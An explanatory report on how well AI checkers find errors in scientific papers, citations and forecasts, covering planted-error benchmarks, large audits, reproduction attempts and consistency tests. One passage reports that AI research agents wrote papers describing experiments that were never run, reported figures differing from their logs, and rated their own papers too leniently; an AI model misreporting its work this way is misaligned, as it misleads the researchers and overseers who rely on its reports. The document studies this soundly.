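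Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the verifier's confidence scores were too poorly calibrated for choosing which papers a person should read. If the scores were well calibrated, about 90% of the findings scored as 90% certain would be right, and people could concentrate on the doubtful ones. A project with 1,000 papers can get a list of suspected errors cheaply, but it can't rely on the scores to tell which papers are safe to leave unread.

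### False alarms on clean papers

The 99% figure comes from Codex 5.6 Sol, but CRED's precision results come from Codex 5.5 at high effort, which had the best recall when Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott selected it. They measured its precision with the help of an expert adjudicator. Codex 5.6 Sol could have better or worse precision, so the two results together may not describe either model accurately.

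The difference could be large. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) tested AI reviewers on planted defects in scientific code and on 69 changes without planted defects. GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently the model behind the 99%, detected the most defects but also wrongly rejected the most harmless changes. But most of the objections to harmless changes identified real weaknesses in the code or its tests. A "clean" copy is free only of planted errors, so some apparent false alarms may be correct detections of errors that nobody planted.

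Zubeldia and colleagues tried to separate the two by judging each system's flags on unaltered papers. In astrophysics, fewer than 9% of each system's flags were judged clearly false, except for two small open-weight reviewers. In machine learning, the share was below 10% for six of nine systems and 22.7% for the worst. For Skepthical, it was 2.8% of 106 flags in astrophysics and 4.0% of 99 in machine learning.

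These figures may be too favourable. An AI model first removed vague and debatable comments, and flags that the judges found ambiguous didn't count as false. Mathematical flags were much less reliable than the rest, with 30% judged false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. But Skepthical's own mathematics module made these judgments, so a mistake in it could affect both the flags and their assessment. A person checked the scoring of planted errors on one paper, but nobody checked the false-alarm verdicts by hand.

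Users complain about false alarms more than the low percentages suggest. Nguyen and colleagues put their review system online, running Claude Opus 4.6, and users received 27,587 comments on their papers. They liked 407 comments and disliked 283. An AI judge attributed 109 of the dislikes to false positives and 92 to trivial or unreasonable requests. If the judge is right, at least 16% of the comments users voted on were false alarms. But users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, and they may be more likely to vote on comments that annoy them.

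### What planted errors leave out

Every system in Litvak's experiment missed the same seven of the 100 errors, and all seven were omissions. In one case, Litvak deleted the statements that the researchers had registered their study in advance and had reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the most attractive one. A careful reviewer would ask about this. A codebook could help by listing what a paper should contain, so that a verifier can check for each item.

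Errors that the codebook doesn't cover are harder to deal with, because the benchmark can't measure how many of them a verifier misses. If a fifth of all serious errors fell outside CRED and a verifier missed all of these, it would find only 79% of serious errors, even with 99% recall on the rest.

The mix of planted errors may also differ from the mix in real papers. Litvak sampled evenly across categories because nobody knows how common each kind of error is, but suggests a way to estimate it. If a checker catches 10% of planted errors of one kind and finds three such errors in real papers, those papers probably contain about 30. This requires knowing which of the checker's findings are real errors, and it fails for any kind of error that no checker can catch.

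Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that when AI models write the planted errors, they may tend to produce mistakes that other AI models detect easily. Results on real errors give some reason for concern. The economist Alexis Akira Toda asked several models to check four published theory papers with known errors, and none found a true error without substantial human guidance, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026). This doesn't contradict the CRED results, because the papers were theoretical rather than empirical and the experiment predates Codex 5.6 Sol.

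Planting an error in a finished paper also tends to create a contradiction, because the altered sentence no longer matches the rest. Many real errors don't. If half of the years had been accidentally dropped from the imaginary policy paper's data, the table, abstract and conclusion would all agree on the same wrong estimate. Someone who invented the data could also make everything agree. In either case, a verifier that only reads the paper may find no error.

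Access to the code and data makes some of these errors detectable. In the astrophysics pipeline, automatic checks and an AI reviewer together stopped 64 of the 65 planted defects, some of which were invented values in code. Real mismatches between papers and their code have been harder to detect. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* reports a best recall of 46.7% on a set of 92 such mismatches, and found no system that reruns the experiments of an entire conference.

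Some claims can't be checked even with all the files. A verifier could download the Census Bureau's data again and compare it with the authors' copy. If the authors had instead interviewed 500 people, the verifier could confirm that their results follow from the recorded answers, but not that the interviews took place. Checking that would require contacting the participants or repeating the survey.

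## Large audits of real papers

People who audit thousands of published papers have to find out afterwards which of their flags were right. Audits usually work in stages, with cheap checks on every paper and expensive ones on a few:

1. A program screens every paper for things it can calculate or look up, such as impossible averages.
2. A language model reads the papers and lists suspected errors.
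3. An agent reruns the code, if the authors have published it.
4. Experts adjudicate the remaining flags.

Few audits go through all four stages.

### Averages that can't exist

Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced the GRIM test in 2016. Suppose 28 people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and a paper reports a mean of 5.19. Each answer is a whole number, so the total must be too. A total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21, so the reported mean is impossible.

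With 28 answers, only 28 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals can occur. If a typing error replaces the decimals at random, the test has a 72% chance of catching it. With 100 answers or more, every mean with two decimals is possible, so the test catches nothing.

An impossible mean doesn't show what went wrong. If one person skipped the question, the other 27 answers could add up to 140, which gives a mean of 5.19, and the paper's only mistake is not mentioning the missing answer. The flag is a false alarm if each person's score was the average of three questions, because there were then 84 answers and a mean of 5.19 is possible.

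Brown and Heathers examined 260 psychology articles and could apply the test to 71 of them. At least one mean was apparently impossible in 36 of those 71. They asked for the data behind 21 articles, received nine datasets, and found at least one reporting error in each.

Similarly, a program called statcheck finds test results reported in a paper's text and recalculates their p-values. For example, z = 1.70 gives p = 0.09 in a two-sided test, but p = 0.04 in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. If a paper reports "z = 1.70, p = 0.04", statcheck accepts the result if the paper mentions one-sided tests anywhere, which lets some real errors through.

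In 2016 Michèle Nuijten and colleagues published statcheck's results for more than 250,000 p-values from eight psychology journals. Half of the papers had at least one p-value that didn't match its reported test statistic and degrees of freedom, and one in eight had a mismatch that could have changed whether a result counted as significant. Later that year Chris Hartgerink posted statcheck reports on about 50,000 papers on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. The German Psychological Society objected that false alarms in the reports could damage authors' reputations.

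Programs can also look up references, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did for 111 million of them. But a study can pass every such check and still draw the wrong conclusion from its data, so auditors also have a reader examine the study.

### 2,500 papers on machine learning

In 2025, language models were poor at finding serious errors in real papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* collected 83 published papers with 91 errors that had led to a correction or retraction, and no model found more than about 21% of them.

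At the end of that year, Bianchi and colleagues ran their GPT-5 checker on 2,500 papers from three leading venues for AI research. The checker looks for objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations and invalid proofs, and ignores matters of opinion like whether a paper is original. A second copy of GPT-5 then rechecks each suspected mistake, discards those that appear to be false alarms, and marks the serious mistakes. Another step proposes a correction. The whole process costs less than 50 cents per paper.

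The researchers reviewed all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They had built the checker, so they weren't independent judges, and they drew the 60 only from papers with at least one flag marked as serious. To measure recall, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers they had co-authored. The checker found 60% of the planted mistakes on average.

If these rates hold for all the papers, the average of 4.66 flags per paper includes about 3.9 real mistakes, and the true number of mistakes is about

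4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5

This is a rough estimate, because real mistakes may be harder or easier to find than the planted ones.

The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers. A Chinese news article, *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), reported this figure in its headline as the share of top publications with problems. That may be nearly true, since at this precision a paper with five flags almost certainly has at least one real mistake. But most of the mistakes are minor. For example, one paper's text gives 500 steps of an optimization method, while a table gives 1,000.

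Other mistakes undermine a paper's results. One proof compared a rule that always picks a single action with a rule that picks at random from a continuous range. The proof assumed that the ratio between their probability densities was bounded. But the first rule puts all its probability on one action, so it has no density and the ratio doesn't exist. The human reviewer concluded that this invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

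The checker was less reliable at judging how serious a mistake was. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, it marked 76 as serious and the human reviewers marked 86, but only 62 were marked serious by both. An editor who looked only at the mistakes the checker marked as serious would have missed 24 of the reviewers' 86. The reviewers also disagreed with each other about which mistakes were serious.

Many of the false alarms came from errors in converting the PDFs to text. In one case, the conversion software dropped a square root sign, and GPT-5 reported that the formula was wrong. In another, the software lost the indentation of some pseudocode, so an "else" seemed to belong to the wrong "if". Bianchi and colleagues found such cases fairly easy to recognize from the checker's explanation. Better conversion software should prevent these false alarms, but those caused by misreading unusual notation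 require a better model.

The checker's proposed corrections also need review. It offered corrections for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and 157 of those corrections (76%) were right, so applying them all automatically would have made about 50 bad changes.

The number of flags per paper at NeurIPS, one of the three venues, rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices don't fully explain the rise, because the number also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that authors have become more careless, because papers with more equations per page offer more chances for an error, and the researchers didn't measure the checker's precision separately for each year.

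Newer models would probably find more, given the rise in recall that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured on planted errors. A Nature news report from August 2026, *AI agents are checking the scientific literature — and spotting decades-old errors*, describes faults that agents found in old papers and reference databases. In one case, according to 程, a chemist named Pios was using AI to predict boiling points when a prediction clashed with a 75-year-old database. He assumed his model was wrong, but he traced the value back to the original literature and found the error was in the database.

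### Counterexamples to published theorems

Auditors can check mathematical papers by looking for counterexamples. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) describes an audit by MathArena, a group that evaluates AI systems on mathematics. GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from papers posted online and searched for explicit counterexamples. A further step verified each counterexample and classified its severity.

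| Worst problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Literal gap, though the intended meaning is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

Almost two thirds of the earlier papers had a main theorem that was false as written, but most of these theorems can be fixed with a few words, such as "for n greater than 1". The share of papers counted as wrong could therefore be 6% or 64%, depending almost entirely on how serious an error must be for the auditor to count it.

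The percentages for major errors correspond to 39 of the earlier papers and two of the 137 later ones. At the earlier rate, about eight of the later papers would have had major errors, and two or fewer would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Tim Gehrunger, who helped run the audit, thinks that some authors had already checked their drafts with AI and fixed what it found. He also suggests that more of the recent papers are partly AI-written, and that a model may have a harder time finding errors in another model's argument.

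The blog post doesn't say whether people or a model did the verifying. In a smaller audit, reported in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own areas of research. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five himself.

Five out of five rules out only very poor precision, since a checker with a precision of 55% would still get five in a row right about 5% of the time. Castillo-Ramirez also points out that he doesn't know how many errors the AI missed in the other papers.

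One of the five papers was his own. The AI found that the proof of a theorem described certain objects wrongly, though the theorem still seemed to hold. His co-author had noticed the same problem a few months earlier, which independently confirms the flag. In some of the other papers, the AI found real counterexamples to the stated theorems.

A checker can find a real error and still miss a more important one nearby. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) received a note with a counterexample to a lemma in one of his papers, and he suspects that its sender used AI. The counterexample was right, but the paper's theorem holds without the lemma. The note didn't mention an incorrect description of a key definition earlier in the paper, on which all the later statements depend. The journal's referee had apparently missed it too.

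### Rerunning the experiments

Most experimental papers have no theorem to refute, so auditors try to reproduce their results. In July 2026 an American company used AI agents to audit all 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML, a large machine learning conference. 程 reports that 92 of the papers made at least five claims the agents could check. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of these papers, and more than 80% in only eight.

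程 describes the other 58 papers as impossible to reproduce. This is too strong, because an agent may have reproduced two of the five claims in one of those papers. The agents may also have failed where a patient human would have succeeded. 程 doesn't mention anyone reviewing the agents' verdicts, and a fair audit would at least ask the authors for any missing files.

The reasons for failure varied. Some authors left out files their code needs, and some code relied on software that has since changed. Four papers depended on AI models that are no longer available, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly, whether or not the results were right.

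In other failures, the paper contradicted its released code. One paper advertised a method that trains only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version trained 6.31%, about eight times as many. Another paper included a table on the reliability of a judge model, but the published code contains neither that model nor any script that could produce the table. The first case is strong evidence of an error in the paper or the release, but the second may only mean that the authors published the wrong version of their code.

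Auditors can learn more if they have a record of the researcher's work. *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*, an article in EconoTimes, summarizes a study called *Into the Unknown*, in which nine AI agents each made 15 attempts to write a research paper. Scientists set the research questions and the standards before they saw the results. The integrity review compared the 135 papers with the agents' code and experimental logs, and found defects in 114 of them (84%). Some papers described experiments that were never run, and others reported figures that differed from the logs.

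The 84% defect rate depends heavily on which agents took part. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity review in 11 of 15 attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4. The other six agents never passed, so they account for 90 of the 114 defective papers. Someone who uses only the best agent should expect a defect rate closer to Astra's 27%, though 15 papers are too few to estimate it precisely. Passing the review was only one requirement, and no paper met all of the scientists' criteria.

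Reviewers compared 64 of the agents' self-assessments with their own judgments and found 58 too lenient, so a bulk audit can't save effort by relying on an agent's assessment of its own paper.

### 872 "major errors" in astrophysics

In November 2026 Casey Handmer, an engineer and entrepreneur, announced on X that his project had used Claude Opus 5.5 to find nearly 1,000 major errors in published astrophysics papers. He said the project had indexed about 150,000 papers and audited 50,000.

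The computer scientist Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, examined how the project's figures fit together. The program had screened 50,269 papers, but only for superficial signs of trouble, such as retractions, copied text, leftover chatbot phrases and forgotten "TODO" notes, and it found very little. Claude had closely examined only the 200 most cited papers and another 459 that the project added later. All 872 "major errors" on the project's website came from these 659 papers.

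The 872 errors therefore come to an average of 1.3 alleged major errors in each paper the project examined closely, not the roughly one error per 60 papers that the post alone might suggest. The closely examined papers included many of the most influential in the field. Either these papers contain a scandalous number of major errors, or the checker was calling too many things errors.

Durrett asked Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, to look at a few of the entries about papers he knew. The first entry on the list concerns a 2015 paper that simulated how the amount of heavy elements in a galaxy depends on the galaxy's mass, and how this relationship changed over time. The paper concluded that its simulations matched observations. Astronomers estimate the amount of heavy elements from a galaxy's light, and different conversion methods, or calibrations, give different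 answers. Claude objected that the match depended on mixing calibrations from different periods.

Torrey thought the authors had perhaps been generous to their simulations but had not made an error, and that evidence supported their conclusion. He found Claude's proposed correction barely readable and thought it put too much weight on a single calibration, which astronomers generally avoid because individual calibrations are uncertain. Torrey had no obvious reason to protect the paper, since he had co-authored one of the studies that the project cited against it.

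The fourth entry, also disputed, concerns a method for simulating exploding stars. Such a method must distribute an explosion's momentum among the surrounding gas without changing the total. If two neighbours on opposite sides receive +1 and −1, the total is zero. Claude alleged that the method then multiplies each neighbour's share by a different factor. Factors of 2 and 3, for instance, would change the shares to +2 and −3, giving a total of −1. Somebody who knows such simulations would need to read the method carefully to judge this objection, because the answer depends on what the factors are and exactly what the authors claimed to conserve.

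Durrett concludes that many of the 872 errors are the AI's own, and that experts have spent their time on its mistakes. Torrey's review can't show how many, because he looked at only a few entries, chosen because he knew the papers. But even the first entry had problems, so it seems unlikely that a specialist had gone through the list before the announcement.

The project could have measured its precision with only about 180 hours of specialist review. Reviewing about 90 of the 872 entries, chosen at random, would take two hours per entry and give an estimate accurate to within about 10 percentage points. Even at 20% precision, the list would be useful because it would contain about 170 major errors in important papers.

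### Errors, failed reproductions and disputes

A flag shows only that the checker and the paper disagree. When Pios's model disagreed with the old database, the database was wrong, but on physics benchmarks the error has often been in the check itself. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Sous (2026) had experts review answers that six benchmarks had marked as incorrect. In most of the audited cases, the problem was a wrong official solution, a grading software mistake or an ambiguous question, rather than the model's physics. After the experts corrected or removed the faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one benchmark rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

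Audits often count very different findings as "errors". A paper contains an error if something in it is demonstrably false, like the mean of 5.19 or a theorem with a counterexample. Anyone with the right knowledge can repeat the demonstration, and the authors will usually accept it.

When someone tries to reproduce a result and can't, the original may be wrong, or the person may have used a different software version or lacked a file. Researchers can usually find out which with more work, unless something essential, such as a retired AI model, no longer exists.

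Torrey's objection to the first astrophysics entry belongs to neither group. He and Claude could agree on every number and still disagree about whether the simulations match the observations well enough. More computing can't settle this, and specialists may never agree. An auditor can still report such a dispute if it is counted separately from the impossible means.

*Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* separates questions about theorems from questions about numerical experiments. A counterexample can show that a theorem doesn't follow from its assumptions, but even a perfect rerun of an experiment doesn't show that it was well designed or that its result supports the claim.

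### 1,140 flags

The computer scientist Donald Knuth has for decades paid readers who find errors in his books. In November 2026, Newsroom America reported that he had temporarily stopped accepting error reports because readers using language models were producing them faster than he could check them.

When few papers are seriously wrong, a large audit can flag many more sound papers than bad ones. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 papers are seriously wrong, and that a checker flags 80% of those along with 10% of the sound papers. It will flag 160 of the 200 bad papers and 980 of the 9,800 sound ones. If an expert needs two hours to review each of the 1,140 flagged papers, the review will take 2,280 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. The checker will also miss 40 bad papers.

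If b is the share of papers that are bad, R the recall, F the share of sound papers flagged and h the hours per flag, the expert work for each bad paper found is

h × (1 + (1 − b)F / (bR))

which here is 2 × (1 + 980/160), or about 14 hours. Only two of those hours go to the bad paper itself. The rest go to false alarms, for the reason that Bayes' theorem gives. The table shows what happens if one thing changes at a time.

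| Change | Flags | Bad papers found | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,140 | 160 | 2,280 |
| Recall rises to 95% | 1,170 | 190 | 2,340 |
| False alarms fall to 1% of sound papers | 258 | 160 | 516 |
| A second check removes 80% of false alarms and 10% of correct flags | 340 | 144 | 680 |
| Each flag takes ten minutes | 1,140 | 160 | 190 |

Better recall finds more bad papers for hardly any extra work, but it doesn't reduce the number of flags. Even a fairly crude second check can remove most of the work. In the example, it misses 16 bad papers and saves 1,600 hours. Bianchi and colleagues use a second copy of GPT-5 for this check, though it probably makes some of the same mistakes as the first.

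A model's settings also matter. In Litvak's experiment with planted errors, GPT-5.5 without step-by-step reasoning caught 66 errors and made 704 comments. With reasoning, it caught 71 errors and made 512 comments, at the same price per paper. GPT-5.4 with reasoning caught 56 errors and made 278 comments, so a reader would have had about five comments to consider per planted error caught, compared with about seven for GPT-5.5 with reasoning.

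The last row of the table shows the largest saving, which is realistic when a flag comes with something the expert can verify directly. Castillo-Ramirez writes that he needs only a few minutes to check a claim that a lemma fails for n = 2 if he is shown why. An impossible mean takes even less time to check. But an allegation like the one about galaxies and calibrations takes a specialist much longer, and one who spends only ten minutes on it might reach the wrong verdict.

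Early screening can also help if it selects papers that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a cheap screen selects 1,000 of the 10,000 papers, and 100 of them are bad. The same checker would then flag 80 bad papers and 90 sound ones, and the experts would need about four hours for each bad paper found instead of 14. But nobody would check the 100 bad papers outside the group. Choosing the most cited papers, as the astrophysics project did, makes each correct finding more valuable, but it reduces the work per bad paper only if those papers are wrong more often.

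Gehrunger recommends that authors run an AI check before posting a paper, and they can dismiss most false alarms in seconds. Castillo-Ramirez suggests that journals could also check each submission and ask the referees to examine any concrete objections. For papers already in print, he would like a public record of reported mistakes that shows whether anyone has confirmed or fixed them. Then the next expert to receive the same flag wouldn't have to start again.

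## Facts, forecasts and definitions in ordinary language

An AI system's answer about a tennis final or next year's election comes with no code to run or proof to check. To refute it, a falsifier needs other documents, the system's own answers to related questions, or people's judgment about what a word means.

### From a sentence to a verdict

Automated fact-checkers usually work in three stages: claim extraction, evidence retrieval and verdict (*Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, 2026). One sentence they might check is "Aryna Sabalenka beat Zheng Qinwen in the 2024 Australian Open final at Rod Laver Arena on 20 January", adapted from *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (Yao, Sun and Xue, 2025).

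1. The checker splits the sentence into claims that can be true or false separately. Here they are that Sabalenka beat Zheng in the final, that the final took place at Rod Laver Arena, and that it took place on 20 January. It also replaces words like "she" or "this match", so that each claim makes sense alone.
2. It searches for evidence that could contradict each claim. For the third, it should look up the date of the final, not pages that mention 20 January.
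3. It compares the evidence with the claim. The final was on 27 January, so the third claim is false, and so is the sentence.

A checker that skips the first step can find plenty of articles confirming the winner and the venue but overlook the wrong date. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how strong support for two parts of a claim can hide a contradiction in a third. However, its system takes the majority verdict across the parts, so it would accept the tennis sentence because two of its three parts are correct. A falsifier should report a sentence as false if any part of it is false.

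### When a search finds nothing

*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) uses three common verdicts: supported, refuted and not enough evidence. *Claim Verification with Adversarial Reasoning and Planning*, by Lo, Shalin and colleagues, uses only two. One team of AI agents argues for a claim and another argues against it, and a claim without conclusive support counts as refuted. This simplifies scoring, but the system then labels a claim refuted even when it has only failed to find enough evidence.

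A failed search is strong evidence against a claim only if the search would probably have found something had the claim been true. Yao and colleagues give the example of an AI-written story about a volcanic eruption near Worcester, Massachusetts. Every newspaper would have covered an eruption there, so an empty search nearly refutes the story. Another of their examples is a claim that a free rave in Watertown would be held at Arsenal Park. A rave could easily take place there without appearing on any page a search engine can find.

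The researchers had GPT-4o and GLM-4, a Chinese model, write about 90 news stories from prompts with false details, and split the stories by hand into 1,337 claims. GPT-4o then judged the 697 claims from its own stories, first from memory and then with search results. These percentages come from the published counts:

| | From memory | With search results |
|---|---|---|
| False claims judged false | 39% | 72% |
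| True claims judged false | 2% | 15% |
| All claims judged wrongly | 4.7% | 13% |
| All claims left undecided | 45% | 16% |

Searching nearly doubled recall but raised the false alarm rate about sixfold. Irrelevant search results caused 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts. With search, precision was 94% in this collection, where three quarters of the claims were false, but it would be about 21% in a text where 5% of the claims were false.

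The search returned nothing for 114 claims, yet GPT-4o gave a verdict on 74 of them. Yao and colleagues suspect that the empty list in the prompt led it to guess "false". Its verdicts were usually right, but "false" was a good guess for any claim in this collection.

Those models date from 2024, but bad evidence can still make a much stronger one less accurate. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 real-world claims. The model judged 81% correctly with no evidence, 87% with the right evidence, and only 38% with evidence from a simple word-matching search. The 81% may be partly due to published fact-checks in the model's training data. On 55 claims about climate, the word-matching search lowered accuracy less, from 69% to 60%.

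### Does the cited work exist?

A citation should make a claim easier to check, because the writer has said where the evidence is. The first check is whether the cited work exists. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five tools on 104 references, 33 of which were invented or had other problems, such as the wrong authors. RefChecker found 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 good references but missed 15 bad ones. Depending on the tool, 31% to 51% of the flagged references were bad, compared with almost a third of all the references tested.

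Invented references are far rarer in ordinary papers. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, manually checked 464 candidate references and confirmed that 30 of them, about 6%, were hallucinated.

In January, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers led to no existing work. After a reader asked about the numbers, İlter replaced the paper with a correction in November. The original program had read the references from PDFs, where lost spaces and stray text made valid identifiers look invented. For the correction, İlter read them from the authors' source files, reviewed the doubtful ones and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. The first audit had flagged 939 citations as phantoms, but none of these 13 was among them, so its precision and recall were both zero.

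The new audit separates "not found", where every lookup finished without a match, from "not checked", where a lookup failed. But a real work may be missing from the databases, and an invented one may resemble something in them. Only five of the 13 fabrications fell into the categories the program treated as suspicious. The other eight had titles similar to real ones. One of these had a real paper's identifier but invented authors and a longer title, so a tool that only looked up the identifier would have confirmed it.

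Zhao and colleagues audited 111 million references. They measured what share had no match before language models became popular, treated that as the normal rate of database gaps and typing errors, and counted only the increase since. They estimate that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 across four large collections of papers. This method measures the problem better than counting every unmatched reference, but it doesn't judge individual references, so an editor can't use it to decide which ones to remove.

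### Does it support the sentence?

A real source may not support the claim it is cited for. Estimates of how often citations in AI-written text support their claims vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test in which 78% to 94% of research agents' citations supported the text, while *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) cites another with a range of 40% to 80%. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), the citation directly after a claim supported it only 30% to 46% of the time, though other sources in the same answer supported some of the remaining claims.

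The systems and questions differed, but the choice of checker also affects the results. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automatic checkers on the same AI-written answers. The share of citations rated unsupported ranged from about 3 to 18%, depending on the checker. On 208 examples that people had labelled, the most lenient checker caught 54% of the unsupported citations and wrongly flagged 10% of the good ones, while the strictest caught 97% and wrongly flagged 75%. When the team compared three of the checkers, one checker accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that another had flagged.

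Goo and colleagues propose a way to guarantee that even a mediocre checker catches a minimum share of unsupported citations. Suppose people have identified 99 unsupported citations, and the checker scores each one on how well the source seems to support the sentence. The user sets the threshold at the 90th-lowest score and flags every citation that scores at or below it. If a new unsupported citation comes from the same mix as the 99, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being flagged. A poor checker needs a higher threshold, so it flags more good citations.

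The guarantee fails if new errors are harder to detect than the ones used to set the threshold. The researchers set a threshold to catch 90% of easy cases, in which the cited passage was a different part of the paper. The same threshold caught only 37% of cases in which people had judged that a passage on the right topic didn't support the claim. Even a perfect checker of this kind would pass a sentence that accurately reports a mistaken source.

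### Forecasts that contradict each other

No document available today can refute a forecast about next year's election. We will eventually know the result, but a forecast that gives an event a 60% chance may be reasonable even if the event doesn't happen. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together, often with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

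A consistency check can be run before outcomes are known. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to an event and 55% to its negation. The forecaster should then be willing to pay 0.60 for a ticket that returns 1 if the event happens, and 0.55 for a ticket that returns 1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so buying both costs 1.15 and returns 1, a loss of 0.15 whatever happens.

At least one of the two forecasts must be wrong, but the check doesn't show which. It also misses wrong forecasts that add up to 100%. A forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 40% chance of not happening passes even if the event is almost impossible.

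Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ten rules of probability into such checks. They measure a violation by the profit a trader could guarantee against a market maker who starts with the forecaster's probabilities and adjusts prices as the trader buys. For an event with forecast p and its negation with forecast q, this is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

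which is zero when p + q = 1. Forecasts of 60% and 55% give about 0.023. The researchers count anything from 0.01 as a failure, which is roughly the value for 50% and 60%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they give 0.057, because the same gap matters more near 0 or 1.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model, failed the negation check on 58% of the pairs made from forecasting-site questions and 52% of those made from news articles. Newer models still have the problem. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the sum of Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.29 or 0.12, depending on how the researchers obtained the probabilities.

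How well forecasters' inconsistency predicts their inaccuracy depends on the check. Paleka and colleagues found the strongest link for the rule that the probability of A, times the probability of B if A happens, must equal the probability of both. Violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score (lower is better) on the forecasting-site questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions forecasters who contradicted themselves more tended to be slightly more accurate.

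One possible reason is that uninformative forecasts pass the negation check. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question always passes it but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. More capable models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent, which explains part of the correlation. The study compared only a small number of forecasters, and while a correlation between forecasters helps people choose one, it doesn't show which forecast in an inconsistent pair is wrong.

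Making forecasts consistent with each other doesn't improve their accuracy much either. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions and saw no reliable improvement. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried several methods on GPT-5.1's forecasts for about 1,600 questions. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score by 2.8%. A language model without special training also made the forecasts fully consistent but worsened the score by 4.0%.

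Their best method used a model trained to reconcile related forecasts after reading the reasoning behind each. It removed most of the inconsistency and improved the score by 9.3%, but the improvement fell to 2.7% when the researchers withheld the reasoning. This makes sense because arithmetic can show that forecasts conflict, but deciding which to change takes evidence. Improving accuracy may also improve consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts made it more consistent, although consistency was not a training objective.

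### Asking the same question again

Repeated sampling applies the same idea to a single question. If a model's output gives the date of the tennis final as 20 January in one run and 27 January in the next, at least one answer is wrong, and a person can look up the date.

If every run gives 20 January, the error passes. A model that has learned a false date will repeat it just as reliably as a true one. Taking a majority vote makes this worse. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 20% of the time. The majority of five answers is then wrong only 6% of the time. But on a question that it gets wrong 80% of the time, the majority is wrong 94% of the time. The vote strengthens whichever answer the model favours. (Agreement between different models is weak evidence for a similar reason.)

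Yao and colleagues took a majority vote over five runs on GPT-4o's 697 claims. Wrong verdicts rose from 4.7% to 6.0%, and undecided ones stayed at about 45%. Rewording the question may not help either. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Raj and others that found little or no correlation between answering reworded questions consistently and answering them truthfully. That study used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where consistent false answers are especially likely.

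### Tests that can't fail

To test a general rule, a falsifier has to choose which cases to try, and people often choose badly. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule. They could propose other triples and learn whether those fit too. The rule was "any three increasing numbers", but someone who suspected "even numbers rising by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and hear "yes". Every triple that fits this guess also fits the rule, so trying such triples can never refute the guess. Trying 1, 2, 3 would refute it, because that triple breaks the guess but still gets a "yes". *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only six participants were right the first time they announced a rule.

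Testing cases that don't fit a guess isn't always best, because cases that do fit can show that the guess is too broad. If the rule were "even numbers rising by two" and the guess were "any increasing numbers", the triple 1, 2, 3 would fit the guess but get a "no". Cases that don't fit can show that a guess is too narrow.

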